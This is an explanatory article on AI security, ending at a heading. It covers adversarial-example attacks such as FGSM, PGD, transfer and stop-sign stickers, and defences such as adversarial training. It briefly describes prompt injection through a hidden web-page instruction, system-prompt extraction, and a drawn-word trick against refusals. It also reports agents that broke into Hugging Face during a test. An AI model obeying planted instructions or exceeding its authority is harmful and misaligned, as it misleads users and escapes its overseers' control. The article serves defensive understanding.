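# Securing AI systems, and why their vulnerabilities cannot be fully removed

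## What securing an AI system means

AI security means protecting an AI system from attackers who try to steal its secrets, alter its behaviour or disrupt its service. Much of it is ordinary computer security, because an AI system is software on servers that people can break into. The rest is specific to machine learning, in which a program's behaviour comes from patterns in data instead of rules written by a programmer. Anyone who can influence that data, or who knows how the program responds to unusual inputs, can influence its behaviour.

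Under the heading "Ensuring security", the *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, tell companies to recognise that "vulnerabilities in AI systems and services cannot be completely eliminated". This is because small changes in inference data, the input a trained model processes when it is used, may cause unintended decisions. The guidelines also ask companies to maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability by taking "reasonable measures based on the technological level at the time". The measures expected of companies therefore change as technology advances, and companies should expect some vulnerabilities to remain even after they have taken them.

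The English version is a provisional translation, and its phrase "unintended decisions by relevant stakeholders" reads as if people were deciding things by accident. The Japanese text refers to decisions that the stakeholders did not intend, which includes wrong outputs from the system itself. The reason given concerns only one kind of attack, but a single class of weakness that nobody can remove is enough to make the general statement true. The sentence leaves open how large the remaining weakness is, and whether the obstacle is a shortage of good methods or something permanent. In the same month, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications wrote in its *Guidelines on Technical Measures to Ensure the Security of AI* (2026) that, given the nature of AI, completely removing the factors behind the threats is difficult. "Cannot" is a much stronger claim than "difficult" because it needs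 an argument that no future method will succeed.

### Whom the Japanese guidelines address

The two ministries created the *AI Guidelines for Business* in April 2024 by merging three earlier sets of guidelines. Version 1.2 appeared on 31 March 2026. The ministries describe the document as non-binding soft law and expect to keep revising it. They chose this form because legislation lags behind the technology and detailed obligations might inhibit innovation. Security is the fifth of ten common principles, after human-centredness, safety, fairness and privacy.

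A company that ignores the security principle therefore does not break the law just by doing so, although existing statutes still apply to it. Following the principle may indirectly help a company claim trade-secret protection. Japanese law requires anyone claiming this protection to show that they kept the information secret, and that it is useful and not publicly known. The communications ministry reasons that a company can still meet the secrecy requirement after a leak if its AI system has the recommended protections and it manages its secret data properly.

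The guidelines divide businesses into three roles. An AI developer builds AI models and systems, including collecting data and training, and remains responsible for improving the model afterwards. An AI provider builds the system into an application, product or business process and offers the result as a service. An AI business user uses that service in its own work, in the way the provider intended. One company can hold several roles. For example, a laboratory might train a language model, a software firm might build it into a customer-service assistant, and a bank might offer the assistant to its customers, who fall outside the three groups. The division matters for security because the firm that suffers an attack often cannot change the component that allowed it. In this example, the bank cannot retrain the model, and the laboratory has no way to see which of the bank's documents the assistant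 can open.

### Three aims, and a failure of each

Information security has long grouped its aims into three categories. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read a secret. Integrity means that nobody alters data or behaviour without authority. Availability means that the service works when its users need it.

The communications ministry illustrates all three with invented cases involving a large language model (LLM), the kind behind chatbots. To breach confidentiality, a user types a carefully built request that makes the chatbot print its system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator wrote and meant to hide, including the codename of an unreleased project. To breach integrity, someone hides an instruction in a web page telling any fact-checking AI to conclude that the page is true. A user later asks a chatbot to check the page and receives a false confirmation.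 To breach availability, an attacker sends prompts that demand so much computation that the service slows down or stops. The ministry adds that the same tactic can run up the provider's bill or use up the requests that the model's supplier allows.

Integrity failures can also have physical consequences. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists altered images that led vision systems to read stop signs as speed-limit signs, and others that caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into oncoming lanes.

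### Where data travels and where an attacker can act

For example, a company chatbot that answers questions from internal documents is built in stages before anyone uses it. A developer collects a very large amount of text, much of it from the public web, and trains a general model on it. The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller, selected set of examples. A provider connects the fine-tuned model to other software.

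The communications ministry describes what happens when a user types a question, or prompt. A guardrail, which is a component outside the model, checks the prompt and passes it to an orchestrator, the program that runs the steps in order. The orchestrator searches the company's files and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The orchestrator may also use outside systems such as a database or a web search. The model then generates an answer, and a guardrail checks it before the user sees it.

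| Point in the service | What passes through | What an attacker could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Web text, selected examples, human ratings | Plant crafted material for the developer to collect |
| Training | Code, models from third parties | Tamper with the code, or supply a doctored model for others to build on |
| Trained model | The model's learned numbers | Copy or alter them |
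| Input | Prompts, images, sensor readings | Send inputs built to mislead the model, or to overload it |
| Retrieved documents | Files, emails, web pages | Hide instructions or falsehoods in material the model will read |
| Output | Answers, word probabilities | Collect answers to extract secrets or imitate the model |
| Connected tools | Database queries, commands, messages | Steer the model into a harmful action |

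No single organisation oversees all of these points. Even the training data may have no single owner. Vassilev and colleagues explain that many large datasets are lists of links to other people's servers, and an attacker can buy some of the listed web domains and change what they serve. The access that a provider grants to connected tools determines what an attacker can do by manipulating the system. An attacker can use a chatbot that only writes text to mislead its reader, but if the chatbot can also run database commands, the attacker can use it to delete records.

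### What a model learns

Several of these openings exist in any online service, but others are specific to AI because of what a model is. The *AI Guidelines for Business* give a minimal example from an international standard. Training the formula y = θ₀ + θ₁x on data might produce the model y = 3 + 7x. The 3 and the 7 are the model's parameters. The training procedure, not a programmer, set them to fit the data.

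A classifier is a model whose output is a category. For example, a toy spam filter might count the links in an email, x₁, and the earlier messages exchanged with the sender, x₂, and compute a score s = 2x₁ − x₂ − 3. It marks the email as spam if the score is above zero. The decision boundary is the set of inputs that score exactly zero, here the straight line 2x₁ − x₂ = 3. A stranger's email with two links scores 1 and goes to the spam folder. With one earlier message exchanged, the same email would score 0 and lie on the boundary. With two, it would score −1 and reach the inbox.

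Now suppose the stranger's email was legitimate. During training, a number called the loss measures how wrong the filter was. A common method first turns the score into a probability of spam, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is 0.73 here. For a legitimate email, the loss is then −ln(1 − p), or about 1.31. If the filter had confidently classified the email as legitimate, the loss would be close to zero.

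The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss rises as each parameter rises. Here the rate is about 1.46 for the weight on links, 0.73 for the constant, and zero for the weight on earlier messages, since there were none. Training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on links falls from 2 to 1.85 and the constant from −3 to −3.07. The same email now scores 0.63, and the loss drops to 1.06. The filter is still wrong, but less so. Repeating this step many times over many emails settles the parameters at values that work well on the whole.

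An image classifier works on the same principle with far more numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 values, and the boundary between "stop sign" and "speed limit" is a folded surface in a space with that many dimensions. Developers use the gradient to find changes to the parameters that lower the loss on a fixed set of examples. An attacker can also use it, keeping the parameters fixed, to find changes to the picture that raise the loss.

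A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each step is in effect a classification with very many categories. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that the most efficient training of a model with 520 billion parameters could take 11 trillion tokens. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and people's comparisons of answers, so that it follows instructions and declines harmful requests.

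The operator's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved documents all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, which matters more for security than any other feature of this design. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the vulnerabilities in LLM applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

### Stating whom a system is secure against

Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it. A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks first by the type of system, then by the stage at which the attack happens and the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge.

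The stage is either training or deployment. The attacker's goals largely match the three security aims, though researchers in this field tend to say "privacy" where traditional security people say "confidentiality". They use the word for both the exposure of training data and the theft of the model's design. For generative systems, which produce text or images, the taxonomy adds another goal, misuse, in which the attacker wants the system to produce something its owner has tried to prevent.

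An attacker's capability depends on what they can access. An attacker targeting a generative system may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, or a resource the model will read, such as a web page, or may only be able to send queries, as any customer can. Some attacks require more than one kind of access. For example, a backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. To use one against a classifier, an attacker usually needs to control some of the training data and, later, the input that contains the trigger.

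An attacker's knowledge of a system ranges from white-box, meaning full information, to black-box, meaning little more than the ability to send inputs and read outputs. Few real attackers have full information, but researchers study white-box attacks because a defence that withstands the worst case should withstand milder ones. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks more practical because they need only the interface that ordinary customers use. An attacker who starts with only query access can sometimes extract information about the model and use it for a stronger attack, and inputs developed against a freely downloadable model sometimes work on a closed one.

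The earlier fact-checking example is a complete threat model. The attacker wants a false answer (integrity), controls one web page (resource control), knows nothing about the model's internals (black-box) and acts after deployment. A guardrail that inspects only what users type offers no protection here, because the attack arrives through the web page. A defence that works perfectly against one threat model can be irrelevant to another, so a claim of security means little unless it names the attacker.

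Every such scheme also leaves something out. The NIST taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves break-ins at the hosting platform to conventional cybersecurity, though a provider has to deal with both. The communications ministry's technical guidelines exclude AI agents, systems that pursue a goal by taking actions on their own, because the technology is changing too fast for a stable list of threats. A separate problem is that a model can exceed its authority without anyone manipulating it. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR described a case in which OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skill in July.

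### Bugs that engineers can patch, and weaknesses they cannot locate

Most vulnerabilities in ordinary software are mistakes in a particular place in the code. In a typical SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and a malicious visitor types something that the database executes. An engineer can find the line that does the pasting and rewrite it so that the command and the visitor's text travel separately. Everyone who installs the update is safe from that attack. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind many attacks on language models, since in both cases instructions and data share a channel. But the same repair isn't available for the usual language model, because it has no separate channel for data as databases do.

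The toy spam filter shows why a learned weakness is harder to fix. Suppose spammers discover that two earlier messages will get any email with two links into the inbox. The code computes the score as it should, so the developer has no faulty line to correct. The developer can change the weight on earlier messages, but that weight also affects how every other email is scored, so the change may send a regular correspondent's mail to the spam folder. A person can work out such consequences on paper for three parameters, but not for hundreds of billions. The developer of a model that large has to retrain it and test it again, and testing reveals only the failures that the testers thought to look for.

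Inspection does not help much either. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit a model's parameters for vulnerabilities as they often can with open-source code. Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions, but the machine-learning algorithms in wide use do not yet have comparable guarantees. Developers adopt many defences because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

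Large conventional programs also contain undiscovered flaws, so if the Japanese ministries had meant only that, their sentence would apply to conventional software too. AI would differ in having weaknesses that remain after everyone knows about them. A single AI service can have both fixable and persistent weaknesses. If the orchestrator has permission to read files it should never touch, an administrator can correct the setting the same day. But no setting can be corrected to stop a faint pattern laid over a photograph from changing the model's output.

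## How small changes to an input change a model's decision

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a model produce a wrong output, such as a photograph overlaid with a faint pattern so that the model misjudges it. Researchers call the change a perturbation, and it is often too small for a person to see. The Japanese ministries singled out models' weakness to such changes.

The formal definition starts with a picture x whose correct class is y. If f(x) is the class that the model outputs, a perturbation δ produces an adversarial example when

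f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖ is a norm, a single number that measures the size of the change, and ε is the largest size the attacker may use. The definition assumes that such a small change does not alter the right answer, so a picture of a stop sign still shows a stop sign.

Two norms are common. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the picture. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance in a space with one dimension per value. Digital images usually store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software rescales it to between 0 and 1. An L∞ limit of 8/255 therefore lets an attacker change every colour value by up to 8 levels, so a value of 100 could become anything from 92 to 108.

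If every value in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels changes by the full 8 levels that an L∞ limit of 8/255 allows, the new picture lies at an L2 distance of about 12.2 from the original. An attacker with an L2 limit of 12.2 could instead turn 148 values from fully dark to fully bright and leave the rest unchanged, which would far exceed the L∞ limit. Both limits allow too many pictures to check one by one. Under the L∞ limit, each of the 150,528 values can take up to 17 levels, and the number of possible pictures has more than 185,000 digits.

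### Why many tiny changes add up

Consider a linear classifier for such pictures. It works like the toy spam filter, with a score s = w·x that multiplies each of the 150,528 values by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who wants a higher score changes each value by 2/255, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each change adds only 0.000078 to the score, but all of them push the same way:

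150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 11.8.

The formula that turned the spam filter's score into a probability gives 0.7% for a score of −5. Adding 11.8 raises the score to 6.8 and the probability to 99.9%, although no colour value has changed by more than 2 levels out of 255.

If the changes have the same size but random directions, about half raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The net change in the score typically grows with the square root of the number of values, so here it is typically √150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255, or about 0.03. Even random changes of 1, the full range of a colour value, would typically move the score by only 3.9.

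The aligned change is 388 times as effective as the random one. This ratio is the square root of the number of input values, 150,528, and does not depend on the size of the weights. For a small greyscale picture with 784 values, it would be 28. This difference between aligned and random changes is why a classifier can cope well with camera noise and still fail when someone chooses the direction of each change.

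*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that if a linear model has n weights with an average size of m, changing each input value by ε can move the score by εmn. The paper also proposed that deep neural networks, which stack many layers of simple calculations, are vulnerable for the same reason, because designers build them from parts that behave almost linearly to make them easier to train. The arithmetic proves the effect only for linear models, and this is one of several explanations that researchers have offered for deep networks.

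### The discovery in 2013

Researchers had fooled linear spam filters by 2004. According to Vassilev and colleagues, two groups independently found a more general method in 2013, treating the attack as an optimisation problem and using the gradient to solve it.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) describes an attack on classifiers that detect malicious PDF files by counting how often each of about 100 keywords occurs in a file's internal structure. The attack only added content, because adding to a PDF is easy but removing content can break it. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear classifier. The attack raised the count of the keyword with the most useful weight until it reached a cap, then moved on to the next keyword.

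The small neural networks in the same study looked much harder to fool at first, because their scores were nearly flat around most malicious files and the attack had no slope to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each file towards known legitimate files, the attack worked on the networks too, so the first result was not real resistance, though it could easily have been mistaken for it.

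The other group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), studied image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they searched for the smallest L2 change that would make a network assign a picture to a class of their choice. They succeeded for every network and every sample they tried. In one set of examples, a well-known image classifier labelled every altered picture an ostrich, although the typical change to a colour value was less than 2 levels out of 255.

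They also compared these changes with random noise on handwritten digits. Chosen changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable to people, yet accuracy was still 51%. As in the linear example, real networks were therefore much more sensitive to changes in chosen directions than in random ones.

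### Following the gradient

The search that Szegedy and colleagues used was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

L is the loss and θ stands for the model's parameters. The attacker runs the model on the picture and computes the loss for the correct class, then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. For each colour value, the gradient gives how fast the loss would rise as that value increased.

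The attacker then keeps only the sign of each rate. If the rate is 0.3 for one value and −0.0002 for another, the first goes up by ε and the second goes down by ε. The attacker can ignore the sizes of the rates because an L∞ limit lets each value change by up to ε, however much the others change, and a smaller change gains the attacker nothing. Finally, the software sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.

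For a linear classifier with two classes, this single step is the best possible attack under the L∞ limit. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. An ε of 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. That is a large ε, but the pictures are almost purely black and white, and people could still read them easily. A neural network that recognised all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers.

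In a network with many layers, the gradient describes the loss accurately only close to the original picture, so one large step can overshoot. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* reports error rates of about 63% to 69% for the one-step method on a large collection of photographs, with ε from 2 to 32 levels. Raising ε sixteenfold made little difference, which suggests that a single step is a poor way to use the larger allowance.

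Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. Each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))).

The step size α is smaller than ε. The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves the result back to the nearest picture within the limit. Suppose a colour value starts at 100, the limit is 8 levels and each step is 2. The attack begins at a random point within the limit, say 105. One step up takes the value to 107 and the next to 109, which the projection reduces to 108. If the gradient later changes sign, the value can come back down.

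The random start lets an attacker repeat the search from different places. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. If so, PGD is a good measure of how well a model withstands such attacks. But they acknowledged that an isolated input with a much higher loss could still exist, so a failed search does not prove that a picture is safe.

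The choice of attack also changes how secure a model appears. The same researchers trained a network to resist perturbations of up to 8 levels on small colour photographs. It classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, 56.1% after the one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. A developer who tested only the one-step attack would have overestimated the network's accuracy against twenty steps of PGD by about ten percentage points.

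All these versions are untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance, and the method changes the picture in the direction that lowers the loss for that class. This is usually harder, since the picture has to reach one particular region instead of just leaving its own, but it gives the attacker control over what happens next. A car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign may drive on, whereas another error might make it slow down.

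### Attackers who cannot see the model

Computing these gradients requires the model's parameters, which most companies keep on their own servers. An attacker can get around this by computing the perturbation on a substitute model and sending the altered input to the real one. This works if the adversarial example transfers, meaning that it also fools a model it was not designed for.

Szegedy and colleagues found such transfer between networks with different designs, and even between networks trained on separate sets of pictures. Among six classifiers of digits, examples built for one caused errors on another in 2% to 87% of cases. In the PDF study, an attack using a substitute trained on only 100 files, labelled by the target classifier, worked almost as well as an attack with full knowledge of the target.

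Perturbations built on one model transfer best to another when the two models are similar. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist perturbations, and seven steps of PGD run directly on it reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. Perturbations built on a second network trained in the same way reduced it only to 64.2%. Those from an ordinary network of the same design left it at 86.0%, barely below its accuracy on unaltered pictures. Testing a model only with perturbations from a dissimilar one can therefore make it look safe when an attacker who knew more about it would defeat it.

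An attacker can also query the real model directly. If the model returns a score with each answer, the attacker can make a small change to the input, see how the score changes, and estimate the gradient from many such trials. Testing the colour values one at a time would take more than 150,000 queries for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, so researchers have developed methods that change many values at once and use earlier results to choose each new trial.

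If the model returns only a label, the attacker can start with a picture that receives the wrong label and gradually make it more like the original, rejecting any change that restores the correct label. The search ends with a picture close to the original but just across the decision boundary. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent query attacks typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. A provider can slow these attacks by hiding scores and limiting the number of requests, but neither measure stops an attacker who prepares the picture on a substitute model and submits it once.

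### Altered objects in front of a camera

All of this assumes that the attacker can edit the digital picture. An attacker who wants to fool a car usually can't edit it, because the car's own camera takes the picture. Distance, angle and light change from one frame to the next, a camera may not register a very faint pattern, and printers reproduce colours imperfectly.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed black and white stickers to survive these conditions. They optimised one pattern over many photographs of a stop sign, with artificial variations in brightness and position, and penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce. A mask confined the pattern to a few patches that looked like graffiti. The stickers were visible, but the researchers expected people to mistake them for ordinary vandalism.

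In a stationary test, they photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away. A classifier that recognised 17 kinds of American road sign labelled it "Speed Limit 45" every time, although its confidence never exceeded 79%. In a road test, they filmed the sign with a phone camera on a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour, and the attack succeeded in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. A similar set of stickers made a second classifier label the sign as a speed limit in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the sampled frames. In the first of these experiments, the classifiers recognised the unaltered stop sign in all the baseline images.

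The experiment favoured the attacker in some respects. Eykholt and colleagues had full access to both classifiers, which they built themselves, and they cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it. With partly random cropping, the success rates fell to 70% and 60%. A real car also needs a detector, which finds the sign in a whole street scene before naming it.

Critics took up this last point in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), using data that the original team had shared with them. But Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their method to a widely used detector, and another group designed a separate attack on detectors. Attacks can also work without altering the sign. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a sticker with small dots that goes on the camera and affects every image it takes. These experiments show that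 physical attacks are possible, but they do not measure how often one would succeed against a complete vehicle, which may combine many frames before it acts.

### Perturbed pictures and vision-language models

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) argue that mistakes such as a classifier labelling a panda as a gibbon matter more now because people ask chatbots to check photographs, compare products and moderate content. These chatbots use vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text and reply in sentences. A user may receive a confident answer that doesn't match what they see in the picture.

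The researchers used ordinary PGD to build their perturbations on several public CLIP models, which turn pictures and text into lists of numbers so that related pictures and captions get similar lists. The attack changes a picture slightly until its list resembles that of a different picture. The researchers then gave the altered pictures to commercial models whose internals they could not see, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. They made hundreds of attempts to get models to misidentify people or accept prohibited images, and the success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

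Training a model to be honest or to refuse harmful requests does not address this attack, because the model answers truthfully and within its rules, but about the wrong picture. The attacker is therefore limited to false answers that an honest model would give about the substituted picture. Zhang and colleagues explain that no picture could make a model with access to live news announce that a living celebrity died today. An attacker who also chooses the question can sometimes get around this limit. If the visible picture is a headline about an unnamed billionaire's death and the model perceives a portrait of Elon Musk, it will answer the question "who is it?" by correctly naming Musk, and readers will wrongly conclude that he has died.

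More recent models have the same problem. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) shows OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, accessed through the same web pages that customers use, describing an altered photograph of a panda as a dog and one of a pizza as elephants. These are selected examples, so they show that such failures occur but give little evidence of how often.

Attack success rates differ greatly between models. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the same settings produced the attacker's chosen result in 91.3% of attempts on one open model, InternVL3-8B, and 31.7% on another, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports a rate of about 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision, a small model and one of four compared. A low rate in a targeted test does not show that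 the model described the picture correctly, because a wrong answer other than the attacker's chosen one also counts as a failed attack. The rate also applies only to the attack tested.

Closed commercial models can be harder targets. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that direct transfer works less well against them because they differ more from the public substitute, although its improved method raised success rates on all three commercial models it tested. A survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), lists attack success rates from 2023 of 22% for Google's Bard, 26% for Bing, 45% for GPT-4V and 86% for ERNIE. The attacks and the definitions of success have changed since then, so these figures cannot show whether models have become more or less resistant, but attacks still work after three years of much more capable models.

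### Changes that pixel norms do not describe

A limit on pixel changes suits the chatbot case, where the attack depends on a person noticing nothing. It describes many other attackers poorly, and it does not always match what people notice. If a picture has black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it by one pixel swaps every black and white value. This is the largest possible L∞ change, yet a viewer would see the same stripes. Small rotations also cause large pixel changes along sharp edges. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker allowed to change each value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture plain grey, so that no classifier could recognise it.

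The stop-sign stickers also fall outside a limit of 8/255, because they change a small area a great deal. In the PDF attack, the size of the change mattered less than whether the malicious file would still run. Text has no pixels, so a pixel limit does not apply to it. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on chatbots that draws a forbidden word out of keyboard characters. A model may refuse a harmful request when the word is spelled normally but answer it when the word is drawn.

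People who attack deployed systems often use simple tricks instead of computing gradients. In the second half of 2020, the identity-verification company ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, including by people who wore masks or submitted deepfakes or photographs of others. US prosecutors later accused a man of using wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service in a $2.5 million fraud. Researchers also examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none of the examples showed signs of mathematical optimisation.

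These attackers don't have to keep their changes within ε, because nobody compares their input with an original. A fraudster can submit a new photograph, and a phishing page only has to look convincing to its victim. A model that resisted every change of up to 8/255 could still be fooled by such inputs.

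## Defences against perturbed inputs and how well they hold

Researchers usually assume that an attacker can change a picture by no more than ε, because a fixed limit lets them compare defences and sometimes prove that one works. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout training and corrects its mistakes on the altered pictures.

### Training on attacked pictures

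Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the loss small on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss small after an attacker has changed each picture in the most damaging way the limit allows:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

E is the average over the training pictures x and their labels y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the developer's.

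Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with PGD. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical setup with a limit of 8 levels. Each training step runs ten steps of PGD on a batch of pictures, then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the altered versions. For the next batch, PGD attacks the updated model, so the attacks adjust as the model learns.

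Adversarial training pushes a linear model to ignore faint evidence spread over many values. In the linear classifier with 150,528 weights of 0.01 or −0.01, changes of 2 levels could move the score by 11.8. If the classifier used only 1,000 of the values, the same changes could move the score by just 0.08. Some of the faint evidence is real, so a model that ignores it may make more mistakes on unaltered pictures.

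The ten attack steps make each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Adversarial training also needs more data, because accuracy on new attacked pictures can start to fall while the training loss is still improving. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes synthetic data as arguably the most effective remedy so far. Developers produce millions of extra training pictures with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise.

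Training a network against single-step attacks takes less computation than using several steps, but it is less reliable. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that failed in about half of its training runs because the network suddenly lost its resistance to stronger attacks. With an added safeguard, all four runs succeeded, and a small network reached about 50% accuracy on attacked inputs. A slower method that used several attack steps still did better.

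### Measured progress on CIFAR-10

Researchers usually compare defences on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. The public leaderboard RobustBench tests models on 10,000 of these pictures with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD. RobustBench also records any lower accuracy found with other attacks. The table gives the best entry for selected years under an L∞ limit of 8/255, based on each model's lowest known accuracy.

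| Year | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.7% | 73.7% |

These are large gains, since an undefended model on the same list classifies 94.8% of unaltered pictures correctly and none under attack. But progress has slowed. Robust accuracy rose by about 22 points from 2017 to 2020 and by 8 points in the next four years, even though the 2024 model was trained on 300 million synthetic pictures.

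On 2 April 2026, RobustBench still ranked the 2024 model first and had no entries from 2025 or 2026. This may partly reflect a lack of submissions, because work has continued. In February 2026, Huang and colleagues reported a classifier with 72.0% robust accuracy and 95.1% accuracy on unaltered pictures. It made fewer mistakes on unaltered pictures than the 2024 model and used 50 million synthetic pictures instead of 300 million, but it was no more accurate under attack. They trained the classifier so that its internal values resembled those of a diffusion model, which already had some resistance to small changes. The same network trained without this addition reached 71.3% robust accuracy.

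These models remain less accurate on unaltered pictures than the best undefended ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench models with undefended models of the same or a similar design. The defended models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The comparison may understate the loss of accuracy, because many of the defended models had extra synthetic training data. The 2024 leader makes almost 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures as the best undefended CIFAR-10 model, which is 99.5% accurate. A company that rarely faces attacks may reasonably decide that the protection is not worth this loss of accuracy.

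### Why the score is an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Nobody can test every allowed change, so researchers run strong attacks and measure the share of pictures for which every attack fails. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) explains that this gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where the known ones failed.

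Of the 98 defended models on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, 16 are known to be less accurate under attack than their AutoAttack scores indicate. The difference is less than 0.2 percentage points for 11 of them, which suggests that AutoAttack is a good test of ordinary adversarial training. The two largest drops, from 71.3% to 64.2% and from 18.5% to 7.4%, were for models with unusual components.

### How far more computation could go

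Bartoldson and colleagues also tried to predict how high robust accuracy could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million pictures of varying quality, and fitted formulas relating the loss to these quantities. The formulas predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic data.

They estimated that approaching this plateau would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times the computation behind their own best model. This would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Such a long extrapolation is very uncertain, and a better training method could change it, but it makes solving the problem through scale alone look unrealistic. Debenedetti et al. (2024), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, similarly found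 that extra computation helped adversarial training less than it helped ordinary training.

To understand the plateau, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test pictures that their best model misclassified under attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the altered versions. If people would also have recognised the other 7,371 pictures, average human accuracy would be about 90%, close to the predicted plateau.

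The researchers judged 727 of the altered pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original object. In 39% of these, the model and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Adversarial examples are usually defined on the assumption that a small change doesn't alter the right answer, which was not true of these pictures. Removing all 727 raised the model's score from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimated score for people to 96.5%.

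So part of the missing 26 points reflects a flaw in the test, but most reflects a weakness of the model. The human figure is rough because it comes from three researchers who knew the project. The attack also targeted the network, so the study does not show how well people would resist changes designed to fool them.

### Defences that seemed to work

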